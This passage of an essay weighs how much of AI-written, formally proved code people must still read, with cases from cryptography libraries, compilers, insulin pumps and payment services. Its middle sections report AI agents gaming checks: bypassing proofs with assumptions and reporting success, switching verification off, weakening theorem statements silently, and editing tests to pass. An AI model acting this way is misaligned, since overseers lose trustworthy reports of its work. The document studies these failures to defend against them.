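| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash functions, AES cipher, X25519 key exchange | Functional correctness | Official test values |
| Ed25519 signatures | Absence of run-time errors | Official test values |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM and XMSS (post-quantum) | Absence of run-time errors | Official test values |
| LMS/HSS signatures (post-quantum) | The same, and that a new key's first signature verifies | Official test values, other implementations |
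| Certificate authority | Functional correctness for parsing, absence of run-time errors for signatures | Unit tests |
| IKEv2, TLS 1.3 and SSH protocols | Absence of run-time errors | Connections to other programs |
| Hash map | Functional correctness | Unit tests |

The totals of 77,700 lines and 49,280 proof obligations don't show these differences. The IKEv2, TLS and SSH code makes up about a third of the lines, and no proof shows that any of it does what the protocols require. The totals also include the hash map, which a person wrote to a human-written specification. It accounts for 2% of the lines but 10% of the obligations.

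Philipp's estimate that supervising agents takes 20 to 40 times less work than verifying by hand comes from FrodoKEM alone. A junior developer spent six weeks, or about 240 working hours, on a comparable version, while supervising the agents took six hours. The ratio is 40, but Philipp lowers it to 20 to allow for review and for the time spent preparing the agents' instructions.

An expert might have been much faster. Such ratios can also be unstable. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports that he measured how much work verification took in his own AI-run project and withdrew the figure the same day, because a second run had changed it by a factor of 52. The FrodoKEM figure also doesn't measure the work needed to produce a correct program, because the agents' proof had missed a serious fault.

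### One mistake in the code, the specification and the tests

FrodoKEM's encoder packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof obligation passed because none concerned how many bits go into each number. The code also matched the official test values for the smallest version, so only the test values for the larger versions exposed the fault.

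In the SSH component, the agent swapped *H* and *X* in the formula for session keys. The standard requires

HASH(*K* ‖ *H* ‖ *X* ‖ *session_id*),

where ‖ joins the fields end to end. The agent swapped *H* and *X*. The handshake still worked because it depends only on *H*, but OpenSSH, a widely used program that other people wrote, couldn't make sense of the first encrypted packet. If the agent had tested its code only against another copy of itself, both copies would have derived the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked.

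In both cases, the evidence that exposed the fault came from outside the agent. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same wrong assumption in each, so the tests pass anyway. His team didn't audit the generated tests separately and relied on connections to other programs instead.

De Moura is more optimistic in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, where he argues that proving a program exposes its assumptions, because wrong ones lead to obligations that nobody can prove. This happens only when a wrong assumption conflicts with the specification, and nothing in FrodoKEM's contracts conflicted with packing two bits.

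AI-written specifications can also contain errors that let wrong code pass verification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a programming problem in which the two numbers in each pair must have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that they not both be even. The pair (3, 6) satisfies it, although both numbers are divisible by 3. An agent with the same misunderstanding could write a wrong program and prove that it meets this specification.

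Asking the agent to recheck its specification may not help. Ma and colleagues note in *SWE-PROOF* that an agent is a poor judge of whether its own specification is faithful, because it has already settled on an interpretation. Philipp suggests having separate agents derive programs and tests from the same standard. This would catch mistakes that only one agent made, but two agents might misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and whether they do is a question he leaves to future experiments. He also wants standards bodies to publish formal specifications, so that the agent no longer has to write its own.

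### Agents that weaken the check

While working on ML-KEM, an agent at secunet failed to prove some obligations. It bypassed them with `pragma Assume`, which tells the prover to accept a claim without proof, and reported success. A human reviewer caught it. Philipp then forbade this in the agents' instructions, but an agent found another way to avoid proof, using `SPARK_Mode => Off` to exclude code in many places. He couldn't ban that feature outright, because code that handles network connections needs it.

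A search for escape hatches would find both, so no one has to read the program to catch them. But the agent's report of success was worthless as evidence. An agent can also pass verification by changing the specification.

Suppose an agent has to prove that an infusion pump never exceeds the prescribed rate, but its program goes wrong above 100 millilitres an hour. The agent could add a precondition that the prescribed rate is at most 100. The proof would then be valid, but it wouldn't cover patients who need a higher rate.

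In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a scoring system designed so that neither kind of cheating would raise a model's score.

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| A proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
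| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

On one benchmark, training raised a model's success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. A task counted as a success if the model wrote both the code and an accepted proof. This scoring works because the specification is fixed in advance, so a program can compare the original with the version the model returns. If the model writes the specification itself, there is no original to compare it with.

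Even a fixed specification doesn't help if it is too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that models earned the prover's reward without writing the intended algorithm, for example by returning the result of a helper function that the specification had left accessible. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many machine-generated verification tasks had preconditions and postconditions that were always true, so almost any program would pass.

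An agent can also weaken a statement deep inside a proof. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had Claude Opus 4.6 prove that one stage of the CertiCoq compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Part of the proof was meant to show that a program that runs forever still does so after compilation. The usual method requires the compiled program to take at least as many steps as the original, but here it could take two steps where the original took three. Claude removed the step limit from the statement, put in a zero and did not mention the problem.

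The change was discovered during the proof of the top-level theorem. Other proofs build on an intermediate statement, so weakening it is likely to cause trouble later. Nothing builds on the top-level theorem, so if an agent weakens it, only someone who reads it will notice. Paraskevopoulou concludes that people must carefully review both the statements and the proofs. Her example supports reviewing the statements but gives little reason to read the proofs, since Rocq had checked the proof and only the statement was wrong.

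### Flaws that somebody planted

The faults so far were accidents or shortcuts. De Moura argues that "a formal specification is the defense" against an adversary who plants flaws by poisoning an AI's training data.

Consider a login function with a theorem that, for every user *u* and password *p*,

if *p* is *u*'s password, then login(*u*, *p*) = accept.

A function that also accepts a secret master password satisfies this theorem, and testers would be very unlikely to guess the password. The specification also has to require the converse:

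if login(*u*, *p*) = accept, then *p* is *u*'s password.

The master password now makes a proof obligation false, so no valid proof exists. De Moura is right about this backdoor, provided someone thought to require the converse.

Both statements concern only what the function returns. The function could still send every password to the attacker, unless the specification also limits what else it may do, for example by ruling out network connections. People naturally specify what a program should do. A specification meant as a defence must also restrict what else the program does, because a planted flaw is often additional behaviour.

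If the AI that wrote the code also writes the specification, the two are no longer independent. An adversary who controls the AI then has an easier attack, which is to leave the converse out of the specification. De Moura insists that the proof checker should come from a different vendor than the AI, because a vendor that supplied both would have a conflict of interest. The same reasoning applies to the specification.

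Someone could also hide a flaw in code that the proofs don't cover. Philipp's collection gets its random numbers from Linux through a wrapper that SPARK doesn't check. If someone changed the wrapper to supply predictable numbers, an attacker could guess the keys and every proof would still hold.

If a component has been proved against a strong specification, a reviewer looking for planted flaws can concentrate on the specification and the unproved code. But if the proof covers only run-time errors, as it does for the SSH component, it rules out a planted buffer overflow but almost no other backdoor, so the reviewer still has to search the whole component.

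*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) describes a stricter system for building programs that check other tools' proofs. The system assumes that any agent might behave like an adversary rewarded for passing. People review each specification, and the system then blocks the agents implementing it from making edits to it. A separate agent repeats every check from a clean start, and a tool compares all the escape hatches in the code with an approved list.

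Philipp tested the system by planting defects. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the rules had six gaps, which he then fixed. These tools run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

Deliberate changes to the code also exposed a gap in the proofs. In an early version of one checker, someone could swap two commands so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof, and the altered program still passed verification. The proofs had covered the checker's decision but not the step that printed it, so Philipp extended them to cover that step. He also acknowledges that blocking edits to a specification doesn't make it correct, since people can approve a wrong one.

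### Code without a human author

A person who writes a program has to pay attention to every line, so at least one person knows the code even if nobody else reviews it. If a company stops reviewing code that an AI wrote, it will have nobody who knows that code.

Reading everything would use up much of the time the agents save. At 300 lines an hour, Philipp's collection would take about 259 hours to read, or 13 weeks at four hours a day. The SSH prototype alone would take nearly 13 hours, whereas supervising the agents on SSH, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM together took about 16.

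In July, Philipp found the generated code readable but untidy. An agent had copied FrodoKEM's logic for each version instead of writing it once, so engineers may have to make a later correction several times. Some comments also didn't match the code. He concluded that engineers remain accountable for generated code and must be able to read and explain it.

By November, no human was reading the generated code or proofs in his new system. The kind of program may explain some of the difference. A proof checker must above all never accept a false claim, and a short theorem can state that requirement. If it rejects a valid proof, this wastes its users' time but doesn't make them less safe. An SSH program has many requirements, and Philipp's agents hadn't formally specified most of them.

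Leaving the unproved parts unread is harder to justify. The November system relies on some parsers, the code that reads input files, that are neither proved correct nor reviewed by a person. Philipp instead compares independent versions and tests whether the checks detect deliberate changes. These are good precautions, but most of the faults in libcrux were in unproved code, so it's strange to skip human review there.

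### Who read what

Hickey went furthest in replacing human reading. Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, he directed a small group of Claude agents that produced a compiler, a simple system for running several tasks at once, and a design for a processor. He read no proofs and wrote none of the hardware code. He focused on the statements to be proved, the designs, and the decisions only he could make.

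His method requires the objective in prose before any work begins. Agents look for gaps and contradictions in it, and a recorded interview then establishes what the person wants. Afterwards, the agents must supply a simplified version of each theorem and a proof that the full theorem implies it. A reader of the simplified version can therefore underestimate what the agents proved but can't overestimate it. This requirement would have prevented lean-zip's theorem from being described without its size limit, but it can't show that the theorem is what the user needed.

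The agents and the kernel caught many mistakes. One log of them reached number 256 in two weeks and includes overly broad claims and faulty theorem statements. Hickey also reports that no incorrect proofs entered the record, but this is less informative because Lean's kernel was used to check which proofs were correct, so the record could hardly show an incorrect one.

Lean also checked only part of the hardware design submitted in August. Of the design's 902 flip-flops, the circuits that store single bits, 288 came from designs that Lean had checked and 614 from code that the agents wrote directly in a hardware language. Other tools checked that successive descriptions of the circuit agreed, but that doesn't show that the agents' original code was right. Hickey doesn't expect the chip before May 2027, so nobody has been able to test it.

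*KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept people in a more traditional role. The system writes proofs for existing Rust code, and each proof the verifier accepts becomes a proposed change for engineers to review. It proved 23 functions in the memory manager of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel, with 1,387 lines of proof. Asterinas developers reviewed and accepted all the proofs.

The reviewers did useful work. In one case, the system kept failing to prove that a step for skipping an empty region of memory was safe, because the specification had left out two conditions, one of which prevents the step from moving beyond the region being locked. A human expert added them. De Moura had predicted this kind of discovery. In another case, the system produced a valid proof of more than 100 lines where an expert needed 34.

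The first discovery shows that specification errors are easiest to miss when the specification requires too little of the result, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look for a problem. A specification that permits a dangerous starting point may instead cause the proof to fail, which draws attention to the error.

Only 2 of the 23 functions were executable code. The rest were mathematical facts and properties of the design, so the Asterinas work provides little evidence about whether people can skip reading AI-written programs.

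In Paraskevopoulou's project, too, the AI mostly wrote proofs about a compiler that already existed. She supplied an earlier human proof as a model, chose the order of the work and reviewed the results. Claude wrote about 7,800 lines over roughly 96 hours, but she didn't record how much time she spent herself. Early on, she also corrected the main theorem, which lacked a condition that the rest of the proof needed. A supervisor who knew the compiler less well might have missed the omission.

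| Project | What AI wrote | What people read or decided | Who checked it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp, July | Code, contracts, tests and proofs | Direction, specifications and some results | No outside reviewer reported |
| Philipp, November | Code, specifications and proofs | Specifications only | No outside reviewer reported |
| Hickey | Code, specifications and proofs | Statements, designs and major decisions | No outside reviewer reported |
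| Liu and colleagues | Proofs | Specifications and proofs | Asterinas developers |
| Paraskevopoulou | Proofs and their statements | Strategy, statements and proofs | No outside reviewer reported |

Even the Asterinas review wasn't fully independent, because two of the people behind KVerus had helped create the memory manager. All five accounts come from people describing their own systems, and most of these people are experts in formal verification. The accounts show what a skilled supervisor can achieve, but not how often a less skilled one would approve a bad specification.

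Outsiders can find things that such accounts miss. Kobeissi found faults in verified cryptographic libraries that their developers had overlooked, and the test of lean-zip found problems in an AI-written program. Philipp and Hickey have both published their code and proofs, so other people could examine those too. Looking for wrong programs that the specifications accept would be a more useful test than rerunning the proofs.

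### What the companies have promised

No AI laboratory or verification company appears to have published a rule for when AI-written code that has been proved correct can go without human review. Metz reports in the New York Times that Anthropic, OpenAI and the start-ups Axiom, Logical Intelligence and &Truth hope to verify the world's software using Lean. He notes that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

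Some companies have stopped reading code without waiting for proofs. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes StrongDM, a security software company that announced in February that no person writes or reviews code in its "Software Factory". Engineers write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores. Proofs would improve on this, because an agent can fit its code to a finite set of tests. But the engineers would still need to ask whether the wrong program could pass.

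## Choosing what a human must read

A team that has checked its theorem, its proof and its verification boundary knows which behaviour the proof guarantees and which code has no proof. The team still has to decide how much of the code someone should read, unless a rule already specifies it.

### Four options

The team can have someone read all the code as well as the specification. That person may notice wrong behaviour anywhere in the program that nobody thought to specify, and will already have read the whole program if it later fails. But an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer read carefully. Reading more than 1,000 lines an hour and failing to report planted faults are both warning signs.

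The team can instead limit the reading to the specification, the assumptions and all the unproved code. A reader who did this could have found 12 of the 15 faults in libcrux and lean-zip. This option fails when the specification omits a requirement, the reader doesn't notice, and the proved code violates that requirement. Every proof still passes, so the fault shows up when a test fails, someone complains or, as with the SSH component, another program can't interpret the output.

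A team that isn't sure its specification is complete can also have someone read a sample of the proved code. If the reader finds a serious fault, the specification was too weak, and the team should strengthen it and read more. A clean sample may reassure people more than it should, which they would discover when a fault turned up in proved code that nobody had sampled.

The team can also run the automatic checks on the proof, test the program and release it without anyone reading anything, not even the specification. This saves time and is reasonable if failures do little harm. However, faults then show up only in tests or in use, and whoever investigates one will be reading the code for the first time.

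### What the choice depends on

| Factor | Read more if | Read less if |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A failure could injure or ruin someone | A failure would waste an hour |
| Undoing or containing it | The harm is permanent, or spreads before anyone notices | The team can reverse it, or a separate device limits it |
| Coverage | The theorem covers one property out of many | The theorem covers nearly everything users need |
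| Stability of the requirement | It changes every few weeks | It has been settled for years, like a hash function's |
| Repair | People depend on the program and someone must fix it quickly | The team can switch it off and generate a new one |

Coverage matters most when the harm is serious, because a reader of proved code has little to find if the theorem covers nearly everything.

When requirements keep changing, the specification may fall behind what users want, and each change can also break proofs. *Adapting to demand* describes how seL4's proof engineers used to build new proofs about a fairly stable system but now adapt a large body of existing ones to rapid changes, such as support for several processors. On seL4's mailing list, a developer called predicting how much work it takes to adapt the proofs "a bit of a black art", because changing something central could invalidate much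 of the proof.

Review should depend on risk, as *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues. A change to documentation, for example, may need far less checking than a high-risk change to a program.

Meta already works this way, though without proofs. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes can skip human review. A statistical model estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, and a language model reads the code. Many AI-generated changes can skip review only if their type of task has also caused no incidents for 60 days. Approved changes from AI agents wait a set time before they are merged, so a person can still reject them.

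RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000, some with a human review afterwards and some with none. Changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. A lower rate is expected because RADAR selects changes that look safe, and Adams and colleagues don't claim that it caused the difference.

Some code at Meta never qualifies, however low its score. This includes code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting. A team that has proofs of its code could keep a similar list of code that a person always reads, which would stop anyone from arguing under deadline pressure that a particular dosing routine is low-risk.

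### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a change has 4,000 proved lines, 300 unproved lines and a 200-line specification. The team expects 0.8 serious defects in behaviour that the theorem doesn't cover and 0.3 in the unproved lines. People read code at 300 lines an hour and specifications at 50, and they find half of the serious defects in the code they read.

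Reading everything takes 18.3 hours (13.3 for the proved code, 1 for the unproved code and 4 for the specification) and leaves 0.55 defects.

Reading only the specification and the unproved code takes 5 hours. The number of defects left depends on how many of the 0.8 uncovered defects the reader can notice from the specification. If the reader notices half, 0.4 remain, and the 0.15 in the unproved code bring the total to 0.55 again, so the other 13.3 hours of reading would not lower it. If the reader notices only a tenth, 0.72 remain, and the total is 0.87.

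In that case, reading the proved code as well takes another 13.3 hours and removes another 0.32 defects. The extra reading is worthwhile if a serious defect would cause more than about 42 hours of work (13.3 ÷ 0.32).

| What the team reads | Hours | Defects left if the specification reveals half | Defects left if it reveals a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Specification and unproved code | 5 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
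| The same, plus 400 well-chosen proved lines | 6.3 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Everything | 18.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The sample row assumes that the 400 lines contain half of the 0.32 defects. Reading them takes 1.3 hours, which is worthwhile if missing a defect would lose the team more than about 8 hours. Reading the remaining 3,600 lines is then worthwhile only if that loss exceeds 75 hours. If the team chose the 400 lines at random, it would find a serious defect only about 3% of the time, so a clean random sample of that size is almost no evidence that the rest is sound.

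Reading the unproved code is the best use of time. It takes one hour and is worthwhile if a defect would waste more than about 7 hours. Reading the specification takes 4 hours, and if it reveals only a tenth of the defects the proof doesn't cover, it is worthwhile only when a defect would waste more than 50 hours. But a reader who skips the specification can't tell which behaviour the theorem leaves open, and so doesn't know what to look for in the proved code.

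The 42 hours change a lot with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the specification revealing a tenth.

| Changed assumption | Reading the proved code pays if a defect costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | 42 hours |
| The proof covers only run-time errors, leaving 2.4 uncovered defects | 14 hours |
| People read at 150 lines an hour | 83 hours |
| Reading everything reveals only a quarter of the uncovered defects | 111 hours |
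| A stronger theorem leaves only 0.2 uncovered defects | 167 hours |

So a team may get more from strengthening the theorem than from arguing about how much to read. But nobody knows in advance how many defects the theorem doesn't cover. A team can roughly estimate the number from the faults that testers and users found in its earlier proved code.

The calculation also treats every serious defect as equally harmful and counts only the losses that the team thinks to include. A manufacturer that counted its engineers' hours but not injuries to patients would read far too little of the code. The calculation leaves out what readers learn about the program, which may save days when something breaks. At four hours a day, 18.3 hours of reading takes one person nearly five days, so a release has to wait or several people have to share the work.

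The cost of the proof isn't included either. microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost of designing, writing and proving seL4 at just under $400 a line, excluding one-off work on tools. At that price, 4,000 lines would cost about $1.6 million, and 13 hours of reading would add little to it. AI has made proofs much cheaper, so reading is now a larger share of the total.

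### An insulin pump controller

Insulin pumps have failed in ways that a theorem about the maximum dose wouldn't have prevented. Tandem Diabetes Care, an American manufacturer, has recalled or corrected several products since 2024. None of their software is known to have had a proof.

In February 2024, Tandem released a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly. The restarts caused extra Bluetooth traffic that drained the insulin pump's battery, and a pump without power delivers no insulin. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 224 reported injuries by mid-April and no deaths. Tandem released a fix in March, but in August it warned that batteries might still be draining and released another fix.

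A different pump, made by Tandem, monitored the current in the small motor that makes it vibrate. Its software could wrongly detect a fault in that motor and stop delivering insulin in response. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025, according to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*.

Another defect affected how pumps estimated the glucose trend across a gap in the sensor's signal. If the reading at either end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL, the pump could deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA lists the cause as a software design change.

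Suppose a controller has been proved never to command a higher rate than its dosing formula calculates. That could have been true in all three cases, because the pump delivered nothing in the first two and the formula would have received a wrong trend in the third. Someone reading the proof's assumptions might have asked how often a phone may contact the pump. The specification might have led a reader to ask whether a fault in the vibration motor should stop the insulin at all, although it may have to if the patient would otherwise miss an alarm. The glucose trend is a better subject for proof, because a team can specify exactly what the pump should do when readings are missing.

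In *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that the software in artificial organs should be proved correct because tests catch only the failures that someone anticipated. Several of them work for a verification company. They are right that a proof covers unforeseen inputs, but a team that never thought about a flat battery wouldn't have written a theorem about one.

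Someone should read all the controller code that can start, change or stop a dose, even if it has been proved correct. An error there can cause permanent harm, and a single recall costs far more than any threshold in the example. The manufacturer also needs people who already know the code in case a first fix doesn't work, as happened with the app. For the rest of the controller, including the proved code that sorts the event log, it is enough to read the specification, the assumptions and any unproved code.

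Reading code won't catch everything that endangers a patient. In January 2026, Tandem recalled a Czech user guide for an insulin pump because it told people to confirm that the infusion set was connected to the body instead of disconnected. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall t:slim X2 insulin pump with interoperable technology* (2026) warns that following the instruction could deliver insulin by accident. Somebody who knows how patients use the pump also has to check the instructions.

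### A payment service

For example, a team might run a service that charges customers' cards for an online shop. The team has proved that the service charges each order once, even if the shop sends the request twice, and that every amount leaving one account arrives in another. The code for fees and fraud rules has no proof because both change every month.

The team should read the specification, the assumptions, the unproved code and a sample of the proved code. The sample should include all the code that handles card numbers, because the theorem about amounts doesn't rule out a leak, and nobody can undo a leak the way the shop can refund a double charge.

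I can't find a published rule for proved payment code. The nearest practice is Meta's exclusion of code that falls under Sarbanes-Oxley, but that code has no proofs, so the exclusion doesn't show whether a proof would be enough.

Containing faults reduces how much code is worth reading. Suppose the team would spend 500 hours on refunds and complaints if a double-charging fault reached every customer, but 60 if the team caught it early. In the invented example, a fault that takes 60 hours to handle justifies reading the 400 chosen lines but not the other 3,600.

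To catch it early, the team has to keep the new version limited to a small group for long enough. Suppose the service handles 100,000 payments a day and the new version gets 1% of them. If a fault double-charges one payment in 10,000, it will show up about once every ten days. A one-day trial has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, and the team would need about 30 days for a 95% chance. Somebody also has to check for such faults, for example by comparing each day's charges with the bank's records.

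### An internal report tool

A company has an AI agent write a tool that adds up each region's sales every Monday. A theorem states that every total equals the sum of the rows for that region. If the report is wrong, somebody notices, complains and spends three hours correcting it.

Nobody needs to read this code. By the invented figures, even spending an hour on the unproved lines saves time only if a defect would waste more than about 7 hours. The team should give the tool read-only access to the sales data and no way to send it elsewhere, so that a fault can't change or leak it. The team can also compare the first few reports with the old spreadsheet, which would expose a misunderstanding about, say, whether returned goods count as sales.

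All of this depends on how people use the report. If the company starts calculating bonuses from it, a wrong total affects someone's pay, and the team should at least read the specification.

### A team that reads nothing and proves nothing

Some people already run code that has been neither read nor proved correct. StrongDM, a security software company, forbids its engineers to write or review code. Its AI team has published the most detailed account of this practice, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), which explains what the team relies on instead.

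The team started with ordinary tests, but the agents found ways to pass them without writing correct code. A function that always returns `true` passes many narrow tests, and an agent that can edit the tests can change them to match its code. So the team wrote scenarios, which describe what a user wants to accomplish, and often stored them outside the codebase. A language model judges how the software handled each scenario, and the team tracks the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user.

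The software manages people's permissions in services such as Slack, Jira and Google Drive. Testing thousands of scenarios an hour on the real services would exceed their usage limits, so agents built working copies of six services. These copies most impressed Willison, who visited the three-person team in October 2025 (*How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, 2026). An agent could misread a service's documentation and build the same mistake into both the copy and the product. The team reduces that risk by requiring each copy to work with popular client libraries that other people wrote for the real service.

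McCarthy gives no figures for faults that reached customers, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. The choice of software is also surprising, because a permission system must above all never give anyone access they shouldn't have, and a finite set of scenarios is a poor way to establish that. A theorem would be much better. The method is also expensive, since the team suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month.

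The case for leaving code unread is stronger for one smaller project, a parser that Stannard describes in *Software 2.0*. It breaks shell commands into their parts so that an AI assistant can decide which ones to run without asking. Stannard rarely reads the parser's code and works on its specification instead. Every change must pass tests on thousands of real or realistic commands, which take less than a minute. If a command is too complicated, the parser reports that it can't analyze it, which is a safe way to fail. Stannard also uses the assistant himself, so he finds out quickly when the parser is wrong.

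Even so, Stannard thinks people should read most AI-written code, because most programs handle private data and are harder to check. His parser is about as easy to check as the report tool, but the harm it could do is closer to that of the payment service, because a misread command could let the assistant run something its user never approved. A proof that the parser never confuses one command with another would make me more comfortable with his choice.

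### Approval and release

Whatever the team decides to read, one named person should approve the specification, because each member of a committee can assume that somebody else read it closely. The approver should be someone who knows what the program is for, such as a diabetes specialist for the pump or an accountant for the payment service, working with an engineer who can explain the formulas. The record should include the exact version approved and the wrong programs they tried against it.

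The team should then release the code in stages and be able to undo each one. A pump might first run on a bench with water in place of insulin, then with simulated patients, and then with a small group of real patients under supervision. Before each stage, the team should write down what would make them stop the release.

Murray and van Oorschot point out in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* that a proof may hold in operation only if the people who deploy the software accept certain restrictions. Those people are often not the ones who read the proof's assumptions. If the pump's proof assumes that only one phone is connected, the people who write the phone app need to know that.

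### When a proof stops working

A proof can fail years later even though nobody has changed the code. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives an example from AdaCore, where Ochem is chief product officer. Seven years earlier, he had proved SPARK code that copies data between areas of memory. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer prove it because it searched for proofs differently.

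Ochem expected the repair to take several days, and he had put it off for years. In 2026 he gave an AI agent the code, the tools and his old blog post about the proof. After a short discussion of strategy, the agent ran for about an hour and made the repair. Ochem then had the agent simplify the proof so that the prover could work with a time limit of 120 seconds per check instead of 600.

This case is encouraging for anyone who worries about maintaining proofs, although it is only one case, AdaCore sells SPARK tools, and the code already contained most of the reasoning. The team still needs to check what the agent changed, because SPARK keeps the hints for the prover in the same files as the code and its contracts, so an agent repairing a proof could also weaken a contract. If a comparison shows that only the hints changed, and a search finds no new escape hatches, nobody has to reread the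 code.

Small edits can break proofs as well. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, rewrote Lean programs and had Lean confirm that each new version was equivalent to the old one. They then tried the original proofs on the new versions. When they moved code into a separate function, 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of those from three specialized AI models. Changing one name repaired 51 of 54 broken human proofs and 58 of 85 broken AI ones. The programs were tiny, so large proofs may be harder to repair.

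Solvers can also be unstable. They search by rules of thumb, so a change that makes no logical difference can turn a quick proof into one that never finishes. *Mariposa* tested 17,043 solver queries from six verification projects and found that the newest solver was unstable on 2.6% of them. Upgrading the solver often made projects less stable. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) found that 0% to 29% of queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the type of query, but its queries didn't come from program verifiers like SPARK or Dafny.

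This may become less of a problem. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, traced one common cause of instability to how solvers count their reasoning steps. In *Mariposa*'s most unstable queries, their change to Z3 removed 94% of the cases where the result flipped between proved and unknown.

Some teams avoid the trouble by keeping an old solver. Dafny's *Why do I need to keep using an old version of Z3?* explains that newer versions do worse on many of Dafny's test cases, although the developers would like their bug fixes. A team that stays on an old version should read the list of fixes it is missing, in case one concerns soundness.

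A failed proof can also be a real warning. *ExVerus* reports that the July 2025 version of Verus is stricter than the August 2024 version and therefore rejects some proofs that the older one accepted. If a proof fails for an unknown reason, someone has to read the code or restore the proof. For the 4,000 lines in the example, reading would take 13 hours, while an agent could, with luck, restore the proof in about an hour.

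### When to reopen the decision

| What changed | What to do again |
|---|---|
| The code | Rerun the proofs, redraw the verification boundary and read any new unproved lines |
| The requirement | Have the named person approve the new specification, and try the old wrong programs on it |
| The compiler or processor | Repeat the tests on the release build, and check whether any proof about the compiler covers the new version |
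| The checker or solver | Rerun every proof and explain each failure |
| The surroundings, such as a new phone app | Compare them with the list of assumptions |
| The use | Reconsider the harm and choose among the four options again |

A build system can detect most of these, such as a new compiler or a changed file, and send a reminder automatically. Because it can't detect that managers have started paying bonuses from a sales report, the person who approved the specification should ask the program's users every few months what they now use it for.

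After a serious fault, the team should also reconsider what people must read, even if the repair is easy. It should work out whether someone could have found the fault by reading the specification, the unproved code or the proved code, and change what it reads accordingly. If the same kind of fault keeps turning up in proved code, the theorem needs another requirement.
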